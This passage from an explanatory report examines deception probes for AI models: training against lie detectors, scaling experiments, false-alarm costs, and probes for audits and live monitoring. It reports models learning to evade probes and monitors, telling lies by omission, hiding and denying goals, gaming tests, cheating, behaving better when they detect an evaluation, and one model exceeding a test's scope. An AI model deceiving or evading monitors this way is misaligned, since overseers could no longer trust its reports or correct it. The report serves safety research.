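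*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) therefore recommends choosing detectors whose failures are as unrelated as possible. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to sabotage code without alerting its monitors. The model could use its reasoning to get past either a monitor that saw only the code or one that also saw its reasoning, but it could not get past both at once. This is encouraging, although the experiment covered only one model and two monitors.

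A stricter threshold on the same probe can also catch some of the lies. In Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive GRPO model, almost every lie scored just below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A stricter threshold would have caught those lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The developer would have to know to try it, and further training with the stricter threshold could teach the model to keep its lies below that one too.

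Another option is to train a fresh probe on the finished model. Nanda thinks this would probably work if the original probe stayed fixed during training. He worries more about developers who keep retraining the probe and training against it, since the model might eventually represent deception in a way that no simple probe can read. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* found that retraining the SOLiD probe on the finished model's activations left the rate of undetected lies about the same. A new probe of the same type, trained on the same kinds of example, may miss the same lies.

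A detector can also get worse while the model's behaviour looks good. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from three earlier runs in which their model learned to cheat. Using the probe as a penalty prevented cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the model's activations changed so that the probe's scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the model harder to monitor.

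Training a model to make its lies easier for a probe to detect can cause problems too. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a small project on one Llama model, tried this with role-played lies. The probe got better at detecting new examples of role-played lies but worse at detecting other kinds of deception.

A held-out detector remains useful only if the developer doesn't train the model on the responses it flags, since that would make it another training detector. Under MacDermott's assumptions, it is safer to discard the model and try a different training method, because then no model has learned from the test. Developers would probably still use each failure to decide what to try next, which puts some optimization pressure on the detector, though much less than GRPO does. If the alarm was false, discarding the model also wastes the money spent training it.

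## Larger models and mismatched detectors

The 2025 experiments with SOLiD used small models and found no clear effect of size. In June 2026, FAR.AI published a much bigger set of experiments, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues ran SOLiD on five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. The larger models ended up telling fewer undetected lies. But when the probe's training data differed from the chatbot's, the probe flagged far more honest answers as lies.

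### Two effects of size

Larger models are usually easier to probe, because their activations separate lies from honest answers more cleanly. Cundy and Gleave measured AUROCs of 0.981, 0.993 and 0.995 on Llama models with 1B, 8B and 70B parameters, respectively. A more accurate probe raises fewer false alarms while catching the same share of lies, so the expensive reviewer has less to check.

SOLiD could also work less well with larger models. In the 2025 experiments, sensitive probes seemed to work partly by leaving the reward model too few undetected lies to learn from. A larger reward model needs fewer examples, so it might still learn to favour undetected lies. A larger chatbot might also be better at finding lies that the probe misses.

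To compare sizes fairly, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe's threshold to reach the same true positive rates, from about 60% to 99%. They also kept adjusting the KL penalty so that every chatbot moved about the same distance from its reference model. The training algorithm was closely related to GRPO, so the chatbots again learned from their own attempts.

### Fewer undetected lies

With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model. Each test used 200 questions, so the 14% is about 28 responses, with a sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way. The team repeated its main experiments three times but was able to run the 405B model only once. For probes that caught at least 80% of lies, the trend was still clear without the 405B model (p ≤ 0.003). It was weaker with less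 sensitive probes, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant when probes caught 70% of lies or fewer.

A lie counted as undetected if the probe scored it below 0.999, whatever threshold the team had used in training. That cut-off caught only about 80% of lies in the 2025 experiments, so some of the 14% might have triggered the more sensitive probe used in training.

The team also gave GPT-4o, the judge, stricter instructions than in 2025, so that leaving out important facts counted as deception. For one 8B chatbot, GPT-4o classified 57.5% of responses as lies under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person who checked the 33 responses whose labels differed, without seeing either label, agreed with the new label on 28. The 2025 figures therefore probably missed some lies of omission, although the overall pattern was similar.

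Probes can miss these omissions too. In one example, an AI assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. When she asked how the planning was going, one trained chatbot discussed police patrols and left out the leak. The probe scored this answer 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave a truthful answer from another chatbot.

### Why the larger models lied less

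Better probes do not directly explain the trend. The true positive rate was the same at every model size, so the probes missed the same share of lies during labelling. False alarms in SOLiD cost money but do not change the simulated reviewers' choices.

Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies, at least when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer. The larger chatbots probably overcame this because they were more honest to begin with. GPT-4o judged around 80% of the smallest models' responses from before this training to be deceptive, compared with less than 20% for the largest. Across the experiments, chatbots told more undetected lies when their reference models did and when their reward models favoured such lies. The two associations were usually similarly strong, but model size affects both factors, so this analysis can't establish how much each contributed.

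SOLiD therefore doesn't account for all of the fall from 34% to 14%. Small models also tend to invent details, which the judge can count as deception, so part of the fall may reflect larger models making fewer mistakes. Still, with probes that caught at least 90% of lies, SOLiD improved the larger models' honesty, as they told fewer undetected lies after reinforcement learning than their reference models did.

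The result may also depend on how far training could move the chatbots from their reference models. The target for this distance, measured by KL divergence, was 0.15, twice the distance reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, another language model. But the team accepts that very aggressive training could move a model further.

### False alarms from mismatched data

In the experiments above, the probe was trained and used on the same dataset, DolusChat. A developer may have no labelled lies from the task it cares about, so the team also trained probes on MASK, the honesty test that pressures models to lie, and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy."

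Chatbots trained with these probes told about as many undetected lies as before, particularly when the probes were sensitive. The cost was in false positives. FAR.AI's summary of the study gives the rates when the probe caught 90% of lies, which imply the following workload:

| Model | Probe trained on | Honest responses flagged | Expensive reviews per 100,000 honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
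| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 300 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 3,700 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 14,000 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 43,000 to 67,000 |

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 responses are lies. With the matched Qwen probe, the expensive reviewer would check about 10,700 responses, and 84% of them would be lies. With the mismatched probe, the reviewer would check at least 47,700, and at most 19% would be lies. Random spot checks would require fewer checks than the mismatched probe, since honesty earns more reward than lying on average once the reviewer checks a third of all responses, or about 33,300.

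The team did not establish why Qwen did so much worse than Llama. Adding a follow-up question about truthfulness made the mismatched probes more accurate on Llama but less accurate on Qwen, so a remedy that works on one family of models may fail on another.

A developer in this position would also have trouble choosing a threshold. The team had the correct labels for DolusChat, so it could confirm that a mismatched probe caught 90% of the lies. Without those labels, a developer would see how many responses the probe flagged but not how many lies it missed.

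### Other models' lies and the model's own

Other companies' models wrote the answers in DolusChat. The team wanted data that was closer to on-policy, so it had the 8B and 70B Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same questions. It usually got the deceptive answers by instructing the models to deceive, and it kept only pairs that an AI judge had verified.

False positives were most common when the probe was trained on other models' answers and then used on the chatbot's own. At sensitive thresholds, it flagged more than half of the 8B model's honest answers. The team suggests that the other models' answers were shorter and followed instructions better, which gave the probe a cleaner signal in training than in use. A probe trained on the chatbot's own answers did much better. At 70B, its false positive rate was about as low as in the original set-up until the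 true positive rate passed 90%.

Detectors trained on the model's own lies can still perform poorly on new kinds of lie, as Hopkins and colleagues found. The SOLiD probes had a similar weakness. They were very good at recognising lies the models told on instruction, but flagged only 9% of the 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the 70B model's. When the team compared each uninstructed lie with an honest answer to the same question, the lie scored higher only 53% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the probe.

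Unreliable labels, which Hopkins's team had also struggled with, may be part of the explanation here. In one example, a logistics AI has let explosives through a checkpoint. Its "truthful" and "deceptive" answers both admit this in nearly the same words, and the probe gave both a score of 0.09. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore do not see the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken. But many of the other missed lies worked by omission or euphemism, and chatbots trained against a weak probe also learned to lie in these ways. A probe's high accuracy on instructed lies is little reassurance that it would catch lies of this kind.

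### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer avoids the cost of reviewing false alarms by rejecting every flagged response. It differs from SOLiD only when the probe flags an honest answer, which then earns −1, the same as a detected lie, instead of 1. The reward formula gives these chances that the lie will be preferred:

| Honest answer | Lie | SOLiD | SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
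| Not flagged | Flagged | 12% | 12% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 12% | 50% |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 73% | 73% |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 73% | 95% |

With a matched probe, the difference hardly matters, because the probe flags few honest answers. The 8B model's probe flagged only about 10% of honest answers, even at a threshold that caught every lie. When the probe caught at least 90% of lies, both methods produced chatbots that told undetected lies in roughly 10% to 20% of responses.

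SOLiD-Defer also did about as well as SOLiD when a probe trained on MASK flagged about half of the 8B Llama model's honest answers. This is surprising, since Cundy and Gleave had seen signs of more lying at high false positive rates, and FAR.AI's summary still warns that such rates could make SOLiD-Defer fail. A possible explanation, based on the table, is that the honest answer still wins most comparisons. If a probe catches 99% of lies and flags half of all honest answers at random, the honest answer wins about 69% of the time under SOLiD-Defer, compared with 87% under SOLiD.

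If a probe catches fewer lies, its false positive rate must be much lower for honesty to earn more than lying. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. If the mistakes are random, lying still earns 2 − 3t on average, as in SOLiD, but honesty earns 1 − 2f instead of 1, so honesty earns more only if f is below (3t − 1)/2. This limit is 85% for a probe that catches 90% of lies, but only 25% for one that catches half. By this calculation, honesty could still earn more even with the mismatched Qwen probes, but the team tested SOLiD-Defer with mismatched probes only on Llama.

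The calculation is optimistic because real probes make predictable mistakes. If a probe tended to flag blunt admissions of failure, for example, SOLiD-Defer would punish the chatbot for making them. Cundy and Gleave describe an extreme case in which the probe catches every lie but also flags many honest answers. The chatbot then earns the most reward by telling the truth in a way that does not trigger the probe, so it learns to evade the detector while being honest.

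### Advice and untested conditions

FAR.AI advises developers, before they scale up, to invest in varied training data for the detector that resembles the data they will use to train the chatbot. If the chatbot learns from its own answers, the detector should be trained on the chatbot's answers too. FAR.AI recommends SOLiD-Defer for developers with little money for reviewers, as long as the false positive rate is low.

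In DolusChat, the conversation always contains the information needed to spot a lie, so an AI judge can do it by reading the text. FAR.AI expects such judges to do better than probes in this setting. EleutherAI found something similar in the Aletheia's Quest contest, where a small trusted judge recognised most forms of deception by much larger models, while probes' performance was "highly situational". A probe would be more useful if the model knew something that the judge did not, but the SOLiD experiments did not test this case.

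The team did not study reasoning models either. These models' written reasoning gives a monitor more to read, but its length may make deception harder to detect. The team also did not study training on tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems with tests. This kind of training is replacing some of the preference learning that SOLiD was designed for.

The preference-learning experiments were also simpler than real training, because every comparison was between an honest answer and a lie. Real reviewers often compare two honest answers. If SOLiD-Defer's probe wrongly flagged one of them, the simulated rewards would give the other an 88% chance of being preferred, even if the flagged answer was much more helpful.

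## Relying on deception probes to audit and monitor models

Outside training, a developer can use a deception probe to audit a model before release, monitor its live outputs, or support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### What developers have disclosed

The best-documented probes in commercial use are meant to detect misuse by customers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from FAR.AI, cites production systems that read activations. One of them, Constitutional Classifiers++, defends against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It combines activations from several layers and scores a response as the model generates it.

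Misuse is easier to label than deception, because a request for help with a weapon is usually visible in the conversation, while identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes. False alarms about misuse can also do little harm. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. When they trigger, a less capable model answers, and nobody has to determine whether Fable lied.

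Probes for cheating are closer to deception probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its reward instead of doing the task properly. But a model can cheat openly or lie without cheating, so these probes are poor substitutes for lie detectors.

Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity in audits before release. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an investigator that reviews audit transcripts with interpretability tools. A judge then scores how strongly the findings connect an internal state to the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test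 and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. This score measures whether the model noticed the test, which is different from whether it lied.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is similar to a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It supports that claim with experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. A probe could be one of several sources of evidence in an argument like this.

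It is hard to find a developer publicly saying that it runs a deception probe on live traffic or that a release depended on one, though developers may use them privately. The UK's AI Security Institute has published research on deception probes, but that isn't evidence of routine use. FAR.AI's deception team complained in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026) that outside researchers were working "somewhat blind to what labs already know". The team asked the companies to share evidence about how well their monitoring works at scale, and to say whether speed, accuracy or false positives matter most to them.

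### One hundred lies in a million responses

Suppose a model writes a million responses, 100 of which are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses and flags 1% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 95 responses and wrongly flag 9,999, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct, as in the hypothetical screening of 10,000 nuclear employees at the suspicious threshold. Reading a response takes much less work than investigating a person, but at five minutes each, the flagged responses would still take about 840 hours to read.

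The developer could send the flagged responses to a second check that takes more time or compute. Suppose this check catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. It would leave about 186 flags, 86 of them correct, which one person could read in two working days. But the two stages together would miss about 14 lies, compared with 5 for the probe alone.

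This improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. The honest responses that reach the second check are unusual, since the probe has already flagged all of them as deceptive. For example, both detectors might wrongly flag a villain's speech in a short story. The table shows how the results change if the second check repeats more of the probe's false alarms.

| Share of the probe's false alarms that the second check repeats | Flags left | Share of flags that are correct |
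|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 186 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,085 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,085 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 10,085 | 0.8% |

In the bottom row, the second check makes the results slightly worse, because it confirms every false alarm and dismisses some of the real lies the probe caught. Its false positive rate on all honest responses could still be 1% in every row, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary responses would miss the problem. It is therefore important to test the check on the probe's own false alarms.

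As with a detector held out of training, the second check should make different mistakes from the probe. This is more likely if the check uses a different kind of evidence. For example, if an agent says its code passed every test, a reviewer can read the log or run the tests again.

The developer could also run both checks on every response and investigate any response that either flags. If the checks' errors were independent, together they would miss one lie in 200 but raise about 20,000 false alarms. If they tended to miss the same lies, the second check would add little protection.

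False alarms also add up over a long task. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored each step of an agent's work separately and set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest steps. If errors were independent, an agent that was honest throughout a 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm. Errors within a task probably cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be much higher than 1%.

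A probe is more useful for investigating a known incident. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the incident and appeared alongside an independent report. If 9 of the 43 runs contained a lie, about 96% of the example probe's flags would be correct.

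### The case for white-box tools

The usual alternative to a probe is a second AI model that reads what the first one writes. FAR.AI's deception team calls this black-box monitoring, and calls methods that read a model's internals white-box. The team built three models to illustrate what can go wrong with black-box monitors:

- One judged the safety of responses accurately on nearly all inputs, but always approved transcripts in which it had itself helped with biological weapons.
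- Another wrote code that worked only for the given test case, then persuaded a weaker monitor to accept it with a dubious justification.
- A third always used the word "incidentally" when it answered physics questions, and denied having this goal unless someone gave it a password.

A probe avoids some of these problems. It doesn't require a trusted model as powerful as the model being monitored, it takes much less compute to run, and a linear probe has no goals that another model could appeal to. But FAR.AI trained these models to cause trouble, so the results show that such failures are possible but are little evidence of how often they happen.

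*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* also argues that probes will be harder for models to evade than black-box monitors during ordinary reinforcement learning, because suppressing internal representations tends to damage a model's abilities and because ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. This argument is weaker if the probe's results influence training, as the SOLiD experiments showed. The paper also calls it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

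*Telling FIBS* provides a direct comparison. The researchers trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some cases, instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

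| Test | AUROC of the best probe | AUROC of the best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (700 runs) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (3,140 runs) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes and a monitor based on another AI model, Kimi K3, had similar AUROCs, but the difference was larger at a strict threshold. When 1% of honest steps were flagged on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than the monitor did. The probes also improved with more training data, with no sign of levelling off.

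The comparison favours probes in some ways. The text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning. Some well-known commercial models did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the same honest steps they used to test it, whereas a developer would have to set it before seeing the new data. In BashArena, they needed to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs.

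Most of FIBS is also simple, artificial material, as the paper acknowledges. In November, FAR.AI published *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of realistic scenarios with agents working in several domains. It tests how well probes trained on these scenarios detect deception and sabotage, and how the FIBS probes perform on the same scenarios as models get larger. This usefully tests whether a probe works on unfamiliar tasks. But the scenarios are entirely synthetic, so a developer can't use them to measure how often a probe would raise false alarms about real customers' work.

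Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments, but they still strongly recommend using probes to monitor any potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking abilities. Since probes take so little compute to run, this is good advice for a developer that has the resources to investigate what they flag. The results do not justify removing other monitors, especially those that read the model's reasoning.

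### One tool among several, or proof of belief

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one tool among several. Such a detector could be useful even if it responded to misbehaviour in general, because auditors would combine it with other evidence. They would need to know roughly how often it was wrong on the kind of data they were examining, and they would need another way to investigate what it flagged.

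The strong hope is that a detector can establish what a model believes with high confidence, whether or not the model cooperates. Lie detection could then be a central part of a safety case. Evidence of a stable hidden goal could help predict what the model will do later, whereas a single bad action may be a mistake. To do this, a detector would have to work on kinds of lies that nobody has collected examples of, and on models that have learned to conceal what they know. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors could not support such claims.

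*Telling FIBS* has since weakened part of the evidence for that conclusion by showing that some probes can still detect lies that a model has been trained to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the same model organisms and a new one. They compared each model's false denials of its own hidden goal with its true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately made mistakes in maths.

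But the probes were no better overall than a much simpler method. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probes. The results are good evidence that the models contained a detectable sign of the hidden goal, but they don't show that a probe was needed to find it.

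The researchers argue that the maths model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. A second interpretability method supported this, and the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They may be right, but an auditor who didn't already know about the goal could not easily tell a sincere denial from a missed lie.

The new model organism shows a more serious difficulty. It steers customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only if its instructions identify them as enterprise-tier customers. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When free-tier customers asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with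 free customers, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it and the probe raises no flag. The chance then falls to about 0.7% with the enterprise error rates, but stays at 10% with the free-tier rates. The auditor would see the same result in both cases and might not know which persona had answered.

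Personas can also affect probes on models without a hidden goal. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the probe readings also shifted towards "true". Removing the directions that the probes read reduced this effect by at most 13%. A probe's reading can therefore match a model's answer even when the directions it reads contribute little to that answer. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect, but the result is a reason not to treat a probe's reading as proof of what a model believes.

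### What a pass can be used for

When a model passes a deception probe, the result applies only to the statements the probe scored. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false.

The model may also behave differently outside the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and the paper calls its findings very tentative. The prompt also told the model about the test, whereas in an audit the model would have to notice it. But if a model behaves honestly throughout an audit because it recognises the test, even a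 perfect lie detector will pass it.

To judge how much this matters for an audit, we need to know how the model's awareness changes its behaviour. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card reports how often awareness affected a choice but gives little or no information about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

Auditors can reasonably use a pass on a deception probe to decide which responses people should read last, but it is a poor reason to give a model more access or cancel another safety check, especially if the audit covered only one persona or the model may have recognised the test.

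### Thresholds, test data and records

Developers generally choose their own thresholds. Anthropic is fairly open about its choices for its misuse classifiers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of Fable's greater hacking abilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider margin while the company works to reduce false positives.

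The incentives may be worse with a deception monitor than with a polygraph, because false alarms immediately take up staff time and can delay a release, while a missed lie may never be discovered. A developer could reduce the temptation to adjust the threshold after a test by publishing it beforehand, along with its planned response to a flag.

Setting a good threshold requires good test data. FAR.AI and Cooney et al. have released their datasets, so other researchers can check the labels. But published tests can end up in the training data of later models, which is a reason to keep some test cases private. The developer holds the most relevant data, which are the model's real conversations and activations.

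Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. The evaluation was not about deception, but an outsider with the same access would struggle to test a deception probe, because an API normally returns text and not the activations that a probe reads. The developer could instead let the evaluator run private test cases on the developer's computers.

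Even with full access, it is hard to measure how many lies a probe misses. In the million-response example, 5 lies remain among 989,906 unflagged responses. Someone who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one. The developer could insert known lies and count how many the probe catches, but this would measure only its performance on lies like those.

The developer would also need to keep records that let someone check the probe's accuracy later:

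- The score of every response, including those the probe did not flag.
- The version of the probe and the threshold in use at the time.
- The result of each investigation, the evidence for it, and whether the investigator knew the score.
- The activations for a random sample of responses, so that researchers can test newer probes on them.

With these records, a developer that learned of a lie from a customer's complaint could check whether the probe had flagged it. Such cases would not be a random sample of the model's lies, since customers notice some kinds more easily than others. But if the customer never saw the probe's score, the complaint would not depend on it, unlike a confession obtained after a failed polygraph.
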